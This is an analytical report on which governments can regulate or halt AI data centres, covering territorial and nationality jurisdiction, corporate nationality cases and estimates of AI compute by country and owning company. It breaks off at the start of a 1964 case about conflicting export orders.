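# Location and Corporate Nationality as Grounds for Jurisdiction over AI Compute

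## Jurisdiction over data centres by territory and by company nationality

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres, so a government can try to regulate AI through these buildings and the companies behind them. Two governments may have a claim to the same site. The host state is the country where the data centre is located. The home state is the country where the company that owns or operates it, or that company's ultimate parent, has its headquarters. The United States is both host and home state for a Microsoft data centre in Virginia, but when Microsoft runs one abroad, the United States and the host state can both give orders about the same machines.

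Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. In 537 of them, a government or company from another country took part as operator, funder, hardware supplier or owner.

Companies from several countries can own, operate and use a single data centre. For example, a Finnish forestry company might own the land under a data centre in Finland, while a British property fund owns the building and a Singaporean investment company owns the chips. An American company might operate the cloud service, and a French AI developer might rent the computing. All five governments could try to order the site to stop, but their orders would have very different effects.

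| Company | Home state | What a stop order to that company could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Finland | End the ground lease, after notice and probably a lawsuit |
| Building's owner | United Kingdom | Evict the operator, also slowly |
| Chips' owner | Singapore | Switch off or remove the chips, if its contract with the operator allows |
| Cloud operator | United States | Suspend every customer's work, from the site or from abroad |
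| Tenant | France | Stop its own work, after which the operator can rent the chips to someone else |

Finland has a further option that the other four governments lack: it can send officials to the site, whoever owns what is inside.

For AI, the roles that matter most are the owner, which owns the chips; the operator, which runs the site or the cloud service; and the tenant, which rents the computing. Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, and left out companies that only supplied money or hardware. One company may fill every role, as Meta did when it trained its Llama models on its own chips. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, distinguish private clusters like Meta's from the public cloud, where many customers share a provider's machines on demand.

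### Measuring AI compute

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, use "AI compute" for the specialised computing resources that developers need to train AI models and to run them afterwards. To compare countries one needs an amount. The usual one is installed capacity, which depends on how many AI chips (also called accelerators) stand in data centres and how fast each of them is. Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, after the H100, the leading AI chip of the American company Nvidia in 2023:

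H100-equivalents = the sum, over all types of chip, of (number of chips × speed of that chip ÷ speed of one H100)

A hall with 30,000 older chips, each a third as fast as an H100, and 5,000 newer chips, each twice as fast as an H100, holds 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000 H100-equivalents.

Any such figure is approximate. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that a chip or system that excels at one kind of task may do much worse at another, so computing power is not really uniform. Measuring only speed also leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal for training large models. The unit is good enough for comparing countries' shares but less reliable for ranking two similar sites. It counts idle chips in full, which is reasonable when the question is who could stop them, since they could start work at short notice.

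### Making a rule and enforcing it

Territorial jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over what is on its territory or happens there. Nationality jurisdiction is its authority over its citizens and companies, including what they do abroad. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, lists both among the grounds on which a state may make rules. On these grounds, Finland could regulate model training and chip ownership on its soil, and the United States could regulate what the American operator does in Finland.

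The same list contains two wider grounds. A state may make rules about conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, substantial effects on its territory, and about certain conduct abroad that threatens its security. A government that believed a training run in Finland endangered its own population might invoke either ground, even if none of its companies were involved in the site. However, it would have almost no means of enforcing its rules.

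Lawyers distinguish jurisdiction to prescribe, which is the authority to make rules for someone, from jurisdiction to enforce, which is the authority to compel obedience through arrest, seizure or force. A state can make rules for people abroad, but it may not send its police there without the local government's consent. For example, an American statute could forbid an American company to run certain chips in Finland, but American marshals could not enter the data centre and unplug them without Finland's consent.

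When both states have good grounds for jurisdiction and their rules conflict, section 403 of the Restatement provides that each should weigh its own interest against the other's and give way if the other's is clearly greater. The factors include the link between the activity and the territory, the nationality of the person responsible, the importance of the rule and the likelihood of conflict. The weakness of this test is that each state applies it for itself, so two governments that both regard a data centre as vital can each sincerely conclude that they need not defer.

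Richardson and colleagues apply the territorial and nationality principles to data centres and describe operators as "jurisdictional hooks", because a government with no territorial claim to a foreign site can still claim authority over the company that runs it. They add that such a claim does not by itself give the government control, which also depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and agreements between the states involved.

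### How a company gets its nationality

*Corporate National Identity* (Milhaupt, Pargendler and Puchniak, 2026) describes three tests that legal systems use to determine a company's nationality. Under the incorporation test, a company belongs to the state under whose law it was registered. The United States and Britain favour this test in company law. Many continental European countries have traditionally used the "real seat" test, under which a company belongs to the state from which its senior managers run the business. Under the control test, nationality depends on who holds the voting shares. Governments have relied on this test above all in wartime and other periods of tension.

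A state may use one test for taxation and another for national security, so a company can have several nationalities at once. Milhaupt and colleagues give the example of Shein, a clothing retailer that began in Nanjing. In 2019 Shein acquired a parent company in the Cayman Islands and moved its headquarters to Singapore, where its founder became a citizen. Western politicians still associated it with China because its suppliers were there. In early 2026 the founder publicly affirmed the company's Chinese roots before provincial Communist Party leaders.

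TikTok had a Cayman Islands parent too, and global institutional investors held 60 percent of the shares, though the Chinese founder kept voting control. The US Congress nevertheless declared it "controlled by a foreign adversary" in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld the law, focusing on the risk that Chinese authorities could obtain users' data or influence what Americans saw. Milhaupt and colleagues see two new tests emerging from cases like these. One depends on where a company's data is and who can access it, and the other on how much influence a government has over the company's decisions, regardless of how many shares the government holds.

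For AI compute, the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters is a workable test of corporate nationality, because the people who can order a shutdown usually work there. However, a company can move its headquarters to another country while the rest of the business stays where it was, as Shein did.

The leading judgment on corporate nationality is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). It concerned a foreign-owned electricity business, a fairly close model for a foreign-owned data centre. Barcelona Traction was a holding company with its head office in Toronto. Its Canadian and Spanish subsidiaries supplied most of Catalonia's electricity when the Spanish Civil War began. Belgians held most of its shares, an estimated 88 percent according to a report for the United Nations. In 1948 a Spanish court declared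 the company bankrupt, and the business later passed to a Spanish buyer. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the shareholders.

The International Court of Justice (1970) held that Belgium had no right to bring the claim. Spain had acted against the company, which was Canadian because it was incorporated under Canadian law and had kept its registered office, accounts and share registers in Canada. Only Canada could therefore complain on the company's behalf. A shareholder is legally separate from the company and has no right to its property while the company exists.

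The Court accepted that this separation has limits. Judges sometimes "lift the corporate veil", treating a company and the people behind it as one, for example to prevent fraud or to stop people evading legal duties. During the World Wars, governments went much further and seized companies because of the enemy nationals behind them. The Court regarded that practice as a product of war and declined to draw general rules from it.

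The UN's International Law Commission later kept incorporation as the normal test of a company's nationality in its *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection*, with one exception aimed at companies that exist mainly on paper. A company takes the nationality of another state if foreigners control it, it does no substantial business where it is incorporated, and both its management and its financial control are in that other state.

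The judgment and the draft articles address only which state may protect a company against a foreign government. To decide who may give a company orders, governments apply their own tests and often consider who controls the company.

### Local subsidiaries

The distinction matters because large companies often hold foreign property through subsidiaries set up under local law. Suppose the American operator in the Finnish example works through a Finnish company that it owns outright. This subsidiary is Finnish by incorporation but American by control. The exception in the draft articles would not change its nationality by incorporation, since a company that runs a data centre in Finland plainly does substantial business there.

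In law, the American parent owns shares in its subsidiary, not the subsidiary's chips or contracts. It controls the subsidiary by choosing the directors and telling them what to do. The US government's simplest course would be to order the parent, which is American on any test, to have the subsidiary stop. A Finnish court might then order the subsidiary's directors to do the opposite, and could punish them personally if they disobeyed. If the American company had operated the site without a local subsidiary, the US order would at least have applied directly to the company running the site.

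A host state can also weaken the parent company's control. Milhaupt and colleagues describe how Italy did this with the tyre maker Pirelli, whose largest shareholder was Sinochem, a Chinese state-owned company. The Italian government used its "golden power", a legal right to intervene in strategic companies, to take away Sinochem's governance rights. Control passed to an Italian shareholder without any sale of shares.

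### What each government can do in practice

The host state has police, inspectors and courts near the data centre, and it can have the electricity cut off. Spain's treatment of Barcelona Traction shows how little protection foreign ownership may give against these powers. On 9 February 1948, three bondholders asked a court in Reus to declare the company bankrupt. The court did so three days later and ordered the seizure of the company's assets. An official immediately dismissed the principal managers of two subsidiaries, and a receiver then appointed Spanish directors.

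The subsidiaries' share certificates were in Toronto, out of Spain's reach, so the trustees in bankruptcy obtained decisions that created new shares and cancelled the ones abroad. They had two subsidiaries' head offices moved from Toronto to Barcelona, and in 1952 they sold the new shares at auction. Canada, Britain, the United States and Belgium made diplomatic representations but did not get the business back.

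The home state can enforce its orders differently, by threatening fines or prosecution. The parent's senior managers usually live there, and the parent keeps bank accounts and other property there that a court can reach. Unlike a power station in 1948, a cloud data centre may also depend on software and customer accounts that engineers manage remotely from another country. If the operator can suspend work at a site from its headquarters, it can carry out its home government's order without anyone entering the building.

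S&P Global recommends that customers encrypt their data and control the keys, so that outsiders who obtain the data cannot read it. Encryption does not protect customers from losing access to the chips if the operator suspends their account.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues give territory more weight than company nationality, arguing that laws covering computers abroad are hard to enforce and that other states may contest them. This is persuasive where the host government is determined to resist, but less so where it has no strong view or where the company would rather lose one foreign site than break the law at home.

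Much also depends on whether a government wants to stop a data centre or keep it running. Finland could stop the imagined site by cutting its power, even if the United States objected. The United States could probably stop it through the operator, at least until Finland took over the site and found people able to run it. The site could operate normally for long only if both governments tolerated it.

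### Cloud operators as intermediaries

So far the operator has appeared as a company that receives orders. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose giving it a regular part in regulation. Governments already use private companies in this way: banks must check their customers' identities, and airlines must keep passenger records and refuse boarding in certain cases. Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers, the companies that make large-scale computing available, could do similar work in four roles:

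- As securers, they would protect AI models and data from theft.
- As record keepers, they would hold information on who used how much computing.
- As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some properties of their work.
- As enforcers, they would limit or refuse computing to customers who broke the rules.

Providers already have much of the necessary information because they need it for billing and managing their machines. Heim and colleagues think a provider can probably use it to distinguish training a large model from everyday running of one, and to measure how much computing each used. A provider would need access to the customer's code and data to confirm what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

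The paper's main example was the United States under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order called for providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The general argument does not depend on the order, but the American legal basis described in the paper no longer exists.

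Heim and colleagues' proposal focuses primarily on the legal entity that owns and operates data centres, and secondarily on their physical location. This suits a company's home state, which can reach sites in many countries by regulating one company. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out the international legal side, and they warn that AI work could migrate to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt the scheme.

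Several of the largest providers also have a conflict of interest, because they develop AI themselves or have close partnerships with companies that do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company's internal use of its chips, so that it could not avoid the rules by saying it had no customer. Even so, requiring an operator to refuse service to one tenant that breaks the rules demands much less than requiring it to switch off nearly all its chips, including those it uses itself.

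Hawkins and colleagues divide "compute sovereignty", a country's command over the computing it relies on, into three levels: how much AI compute is on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the vendors whose chips are inside. The imagined site is in Finland, its owner is British if one means the building or Singaporean if one means the chips, and its chip vendor is probably American. The American cloud operator does not fit neatly, because the second level is based on the assumption that the company providing the service also owns the data centre. This is often true of the large cloud companies but less true of sites with many parties.

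Hawkins and colleagues applied the scheme to nine public cloud providers with about 70 percent of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 132 cloud regions (clusters of connected data centres) with AI chips in 33 countries. Only the United States, China and a few European countries had both AI compute on their territory and a domestic company operating it. The census left out smaller local providers, so it probably understates how many countries have some compute of their own. The vendor level involves different laws from the other two levels, chiefly controls on chip sales (see "US export rules based on location and headquarters").

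### Buterin's soft pause

Who can stop most data centres at once is a much larger question than who can stop one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set out a plan for such a shutdown in *d/acc* (2025), an essay on technologies that favour defence over attack. He would start with rules on legal liability for harm from AI. If he became convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would want the world to have a standing ability to cut available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. This would give people time to prepare at a critical moment, such as when a near-superintelligent AI began to do things that risked catastrophe. He thinks a year of preparation on a wartime footing could achieve as much as a century of complacency.

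Buterin mentions existing proposals to register AI hardware and verify its location. Registration and verification would help governments trying to pause AI by legal order, since a state cannot apply an order to chips it does not know about. The pause's target largely determines how much of the world's AI compute those governments would need to reach (see "Which countries must join for a pause to cover 90 percent of AI compute").

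His more advanced version would rely less on orders. Manufacturers would build a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware, and the hardware would keep running only if it received a weekly signature from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military affiliation. Any one body could therefore start a pause by withholding its signature, but all three would have to agree to end it. This also means that a single obstructive or compromised body could halt most of the world's AI.

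The signatures would be the same for every device, so nobody could authorise one company's or one army's chips without authorising all the others. Buterin regards this as an advantage over shutdowns by law, which he expects to acquire exemptions for militaries and other favoured users. The signing bodies therefore could not leave, say, 5 percent of the covered chips on, and only hardware outside the scheme would keep running during a pause.

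Buterin deliberately accepts such a remainder. He aims for 90 to 99 percent and leaves consumer hardware alone because he hopes to avoid putting kill switches in people's laptops or forcing harsh measures on small countries. A plan to stop every chip would need the consent of every government that hosted any, or the means to coerce it. His plan could still work if some governments refused, provided their countries did not have much AI compute between them.

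Buterin also wants the limits to apply equally to everyone. He contrasts this with the view of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who has argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then in effect force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of an arms race with those of concentrated power. A pause that relied on nationality jurisdiction alone raises a milder form of the same worry, because the few governments whose companies run most of the world's AI chips would decide when data centres in other countries shut down. Requiring host states' agreement as well would spread that decision more widely but make the pause harder to arrange.

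Buterin calls his proposals temporary stopgaps because he expects that laptops will probably be able to do in about five years what supercomputers can do today. The signature chip would act on a device regardless of its location or owner, so a dispute between host and home state could not keep the device running. But its more immediate limit is that it would work only in hardware built with it. Some government would first have to require manufacturers to include it, and chips already in data centres without it would keep running until someone with authority over the site or the company ordered them off.

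## Where AI chips are installed and which countries' companies own them

No government keeps a public register of the world's AI chips, so every figure for a country's share is an estimate from indirect evidence. Researchers can use customs records to find out where chips went, but rarely who owns them now. Chip makers' sales figures help identify the buyers, but a buyer in California may install its chips in Norway. Reports on individual data centres often name both the place and the company, but many sites have no public report.

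### Tracing chips through customs

The best figures for location come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and hardware. In October 2026 it published an estimate that combines worldwide customs records with data on the chips China produces for itself. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 percent, including Chinese-made chips. All other countries combined received about 18 percent.

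Customs records are useful here because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimate. (Packaging joins the processor to its memory in one unit.) Most chips therefore have to leave Taiwan and pass through customs before anyone can use them.

The same article gives two more of Epoch's results. The United States received 78 percent of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, so its lead is growing. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only 10 percent of the computing power. Both results are second-hand, and the article wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, but its headline numbers match Epoch's own.

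In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI's Josh You calculated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, more than a third of all AI compute sold by mid-2026 was sold in the first half of that year. If the United States continued to receive 78 percent of new compute, its share of the total would rise from 72 to about 74 percent by the end of 2026.

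Customs records have several weaknesses as a source. They list the type and value of goods, which researchers have to convert into computing power. A chip may cross several borders, first as a component and later inside a server, so researchers may count it twice or lose track of it. Smugglers misdeclare goods. The records also don't show which building a chip went to after it entered a country, whether anyone has switched it on or which company controls it.

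### Counting known sites

Before the customs estimate, the usual figures were 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), whose dataset draws on company announcements, supercomputer rankings and reports on how developers trained well-known models. The dataset includes systems with chips suited to large-scale AI training and at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading system when they began operating. The shares are for March 2025, and Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, gave the same shares for May 2025.

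Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and coverage varies widely by company. They found about 43 percent of Meta's compute, 20 percent of Microsoft's, 10 percent of Amazon's and none of Apple's. They also found less than 4 percent of Google's own chips (TPUs) and about 2 percent of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. With so much missing, one newly discovered site can change a country's share. China's share in the dataset doubled from about 20 percent in 2019 to about 40 percent in early 2022, then fell to 15 percent, and Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the peak was real.

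They nevertheless regard the country shares as fairly reliable, partly because their data captured about the same proportion of computing capacity in China as elsewhere. They estimated the Chinese proportion at 10 to 20 percent by comparing their total for China with a market research firm's estimate. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch's data up to July 2025, were more cautious. They treated the Chinese figures as a lower limit because the data include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

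For the United States, the two methods agree closely. Customs records and public reports of sites have different errors, so it is unlikely that both would produce a figure between 72 and 75 percent by chance. The figures for China, 10 and 15 percent, are further apart, partly because of the units (see below).

Epoch AI also studies the largest sites individually, and by July 2026 it had listed more than 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Together they represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 percent of AI compute deployed worldwide. This implies a world total of about 44 million, though the figure is rough because some of the listed sites were unfinished.

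Only three of the 60 largest sites were in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. However, a list of the largest sites is a poor guide to national totals, because a country could hold a great deal of compute in medium-sized data centres that are not on the list.

### The other 18 percent

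Estimates for other countries are much weaker. In March 2025, the sites known to Pilz and colleagues added up to 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. Based on the performance figures behind these totals, the European Union had about 5 percent of the dataset's compute, and all the remaining countries together had another 5 percent. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had long been important in supercomputing but by then played only a marginal role.

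These two shares add up to 10 percent, while the customs estimate leaves 18 percent for the same countries. Parts of the gap could come from sites too small or obscure for the earlier dataset to include, from growth since early 2025, and from chips that were recorded as entering a country but ended up elsewhere.

A later comparison suggests that Europe's share is still small. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) found in *The Compute Coalition* that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appeared to have less combined computing power than one American site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic. They knew of no major AI site in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

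The Oxford census of cloud regions by Hawkins and colleagues found AI chips in 33 countries. If the 31 countries other than the United States and China divided the 18 percent equally, each would have about 0.6 percent. The real division is certainly less equal, but the census doesn't measure how unequal it is, because it counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand.

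One tempting substitute is the number of ordinary servers, for which there are figures for more countries. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, gives these totals:

| Country | Installed servers, millions |
|---|---|
| United States | 33.4 |
| China | 21.2 |
| United Kingdom | 2.7 |
| Germany | 2.5 |
| Japan | 2.2 |
| India | 2.0 |
| France | 1.6 |
| Canada | 1.2 |

By this measure the United States has 1.6 times as much as China, but by Epoch's customs estimate it has about seven times as much AI compute. Most servers run websites, databases and office software and contain no AI chips, so the smaller countries' totals are weak evidence of how much AI compute they have.

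### Why China's share depends on the unit

If China has 18 percent of the world's AI chips but 10 percent of their computing power, then the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, since (10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.5. 何 attributes the difference to China's reliance on weaker chip models and to export controls. Chip counts can be misleading even within one product line. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster.

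H100-equivalents adjust chip counts for speed, but the result depends on the length of the numbers used to measure speed. AI chips can work with numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and an H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset on who holds the world's AI chips, uses 8-bit speeds, or a chip's 16-bit speed if it has no 8-bit mode. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but cannot process 8-bit numbers therefore counts as about half an H100.

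This affects China more than the United States. In Pilz and colleagues' figures for March 2025, China had 13 percent as much compute as the United States in H100-equivalents, but 21 percent as much at 16-bit speed. Their 15 percent share for China is based on 16-bit speed, so it would have been lower in H100-equivalents and closer to the customs estimate.

Measuring data centres in gigawatts, as governments and developers often do in announcements, would also raise China's share, because older and weaker chips use more electricity for the same work. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading systems improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. If, for illustration, the chips in China were on average two years behind in efficiency, they would need about 1.8 times as much power per unit of computing, and China's 10 percent of computing power would draw about 17 percent of the electricity.

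Gigawatts from different years are also hard to compare. Epoch AI expects a one-gigawatt data centre in Jamnagar, India, due in 2027, to hold about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. It expects a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, due in 2030, to hold about 20 million, or 4 million per gigawatt. Epoch AI calls the Abu Dhabi figure a very rough estimate based on the site's power supply and completion date.

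Even H100-equivalents can be a misleading measure of capacity for the everyday running of AI models, because memory often matters more than calculating speed. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, has about a seventh of the H100's raw computing power, but Pilz and colleagues note that it performs about as well on some of this work. Epoch AI has developed a separate index for running models, by which the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

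The right unit for measuring compute in a pause therefore depends on the purpose of the pause. H100-equivalents are reasonable if governments mainly want to stop the training of large new models. If they also want to stop existing models from running, China matters more than its 10 percent share suggests.

### Counting chips by owner

Epoch AI bases its ownership dataset on chip makers' sales. It estimates how much computing power Nvidia, AMD, Google's supplier Broadcom and others have delivered, then divides that among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median result. In its latest published estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

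All five are American, so American companies owned at least 71 percent. The true figure must be higher, since the remainder includes other large American owners, such as the cloud company CoreWeave and SpaceX, which took over the AI developer xAI and its data centres. It is hard to determine how much higher, because Epoch AI assigns a significant minority of the world's compute to "Other".

The dataset attributes rented chips to the cloud company rather than its customer. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, and most of it appears under Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate dataset that estimates how much compute the leading developers use. Counting chips by owner or by user gives the same nationality for OpenAI and Anthropic, because their cloud providers are also American, but it gives different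 nationalities when a Chinese company rents American-owned chips abroad.

Epoch AI also defines ownership loosely. Where outside investors own part of a data centre, it may still assign all the compute to the technology company involved. This matters less for jurisdiction than for accounting, because a government that wanted the chips switched off would probably go to the technology company first.

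Timing is another source of error. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and weeks or months can pass before the chips start running. In a market that grows 2.5-fold a year, an average delay of three months would mean that about a fifth of the counted compute was not yet running.

### Chinese companies and smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* describes a single China category of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China. The category excludes chips from other Chinese makers and all smuggled chips.

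Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. It compared two calculations, whose ranges overlapped substantially. One started with allegations that particular shipments had been diverted, and corrected for false reports and undiscovered cases. The other added up the trade of dealers who resell smuggled chips inside China. Both include only chips that entered China, not chips abroad that Chinese customers use over a network.

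Other evidence points to a large trade. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025, counted as individual chips rather than H100-equivalents. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded far more server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded as exports to China.

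According to Epoch AI, 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be roughly a third of China's total. China would then have about 2 million, including 1.3 million that were imported legally or made in China. If the world had about 44 million in mid-2026 and the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it had about 28 million at the end of 2025. Chinese companies therefore owned about 5 percent of the world's AI compute excluding smuggled chips and about 7 percent including them. Over the full range of the smuggling estimate, their share would be between 6 and 10 percent. The smuggled chips don't change the world total, which already includes them as sales to other buyers.

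The customs estimate of 10 percent for China is at the upper end of this range. It includes Chinese production, which may explain part of the difference, since the ownership category omits the smaller Chinese chip makers. But Chinese production is unlikely to explain all of it, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. For a calculation about a pause, 10 percent is the safer figure, because underestimating China's share would make a pause without China look more effective than it would be.

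### Who operates data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how much compute American companies have abroad. They studied 775 data centre projects and recorded each one's host country and, where they could find it, the operator's nationality. Neither the customs estimate nor the ownership dataset shows how much of this compute is abroad, and Epoch AI considers the location of each owner's chips outside the scope of its ownership project.

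They searched for projects in 193 countries, found some in 123, and stopped collecting in the third quarter of 2024. Few projects publish the number of their chips, so they used reported investment as a substitute for computing capacity. The projects were worth 360 billion dollars in total. They divided among operators as follows:

| Operator | All projects | All investment | AI projects | AI investment |
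|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| From another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran less than a fifth of the projects but accounted for almost half of the investment, because their projects were much larger. Excluding projects inside China, Chinese companies accounted for only 1 percent of the investment. In 26 countries, all the investment that Richardson and colleagues could link to an operator was in projects run by American companies. In eight others, mainly in Africa and South Asia, it was all in projects run by Chinese companies. Only five countries had both American and Chinese operators: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia.

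Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could claim authority over by territory or through American operators. They took 54 percent as the American share by location and added 48 percent of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

Using the 56 percent figure for AI projects gives 0.80. They call this an initial estimate, and several of its inputs are weak.

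The 54 percent figure comes from Synergy Research Group and covers the capacity of all hyperscale data centres, including those that store files and run ordinary software. Epoch's 72 percent is a better starting point for AI compute. Using it and changing nothing else would raise the result to 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.56 = 0.88.

That is too high, because the remaining 28 percent includes China. Epoch estimates that China has more than a third of the AI compute outside the United States, but Chinese operators account for only 5 percent of the investment that Richardson and colleagues found and almost none of the AI investment. Projects in China are clearly missing from the data. It is better to set China's 10 percent aside, assume that American companies operate almost nothing there, and apply the 56 percent only to the other countries' 18 percent, which gives 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.56 = 0.82.

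Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for a quarter of the AI investment, or for 36 percent of all investment. Some of these projects were only planned and may not have had an operator yet. If American companies operated every AI project whose operator is unknown, the American share outside the United States and China would be 81 percent instead of 56 percent, and the total would be 0.87. American companies accounted for about three quarters of the AI investment with a known operator. If they also accounted for three quarters of the rest, the total would be about 0.85.

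The age of the data is a more serious problem. If AI compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, roughly four fifths of the stock in mid-2026 was added after Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data. They included planned projects, which captures part of the later growth but also counts data centres that may never be built. About 12 percent of the projects had reported delays, cancellations or other setbacks.

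The way they searched may also have affected the sample. They asked an AI search tool whether each country had "sovereign compute projects", including partnerships with large companies. This wording probably turned up more projects with government involvement than a search for ordinary commercial data centres would have. Private companies owned about 80 percent of the AI supercomputing capacity that Pilz and colleagues found, whereas this sample had similar numbers of private, public and mixed projects.

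Using investment as a proxy for computing power is easier to defend. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that computing equipment costs about the same everywhere and makes up most of the cost of an AI data centre, so a billion dollars spent on one in India should buy roughly as much compute as a billion spent in Sweden. Investment is a less reliable proxy when comparing AI sites with ordinary data centres, which is another reason to prefer the 56 percent figure to the 48 percent one.

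A site's operator also does not always control the chips there. Richardson and colleagues' list of well-known operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents space and power to customers who bring their own machines. The researchers checked each case by hand, but an order to a company like Equinix might let a government cut off a site's power without giving it any control over what runs on the chips.

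### Location against nationality

The table below combines these estimates as percentages of the world's AI compute. "Measured" figures come from incomplete data on chips. "Inferred" figures come from other figures or from operators' shares of investment.

| Location of the chips | American companies | Chinese companies | Other companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nearly 72 (inferred) | Close to 0 (inferred) | Small (inferred) | 72 (measured) |
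| China | Close to 0 (inferred) | Nearly 10 (inferred) | Close to 0 (inferred) | About 10 (measured) |
| All other countries | 10–15 (inferred) | Under 1 (inferred) | 3–8 (inferred) | About 18 (remainder) |
| World | 82–87 (inferred) | About 10 (inferred) | 3–8 (inferred) | 100 |

The ownership data are a partial check on the bottom row. Five American hyperscalers held 71 percent at the end of 2025, so CoreWeave, SpaceX and all other American owners would need another 11 percent between them for the American total to reach 82 percent. That is plausible, since companies other than the five hyperscalers and the Chinese buyers held about 24 percent.

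The cells for the United States and China are based mostly on a lack of evidence of large foreign holdings. There are some exceptions, such as the 300-megawatt site in New Jersey planned by Nebius, a cloud company headquartered in Amsterdam. Foreign-owned chips in the United States would slightly reduce the American companies' total, but the US government could still regulate those chips as the host state.

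The estimate for Chinese companies' compute in third countries, under 1 percent, is the least certain in the table. It is based on projects announced by late 2024, and Richardson and colleagues think they probably underestimated Chinese operators' holdings. The estimate also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent from others, which the table lists under the nationality of the company that owns or operates them.

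The state where AI chips are installed (the host state) and the state whose companies own them (the home state) differ mainly for the 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute that American companies own in other countries. The world total is about 44 million H100-equivalents, so this share is between 4 and 7 million, at least twice the total AI compute that Epoch's figures imply for China at the end of 2025.

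## Conflicting orders from home and host governments, from the 1982 pipeline ban to the CLOUD Act

The US government and a host government could give opposite orders about AI chips that American companies own abroad. Companies have faced such conflicts before, over truck trailers, gas compressors and emails. The trailer and compressor cases are the closest to an AI pause, because the home government told a company to stop and the host government told it to continue.

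### Fruehauf's trailers for China

In December 1964 Fruehauf-France, a trailer manufacturer, agreed to supply equipment to the French truck maker Berliet, which planned to export it to China. The American company Fruehauf Corporation owned two thirds of Fruehauf-France's shares and controlled five of the eight seats on its board. The US Treasury, which enforced an embargo on China, ordered the parent company to stop the contract. The parent's senior managers faced criminal penalties in the United States if they refused.

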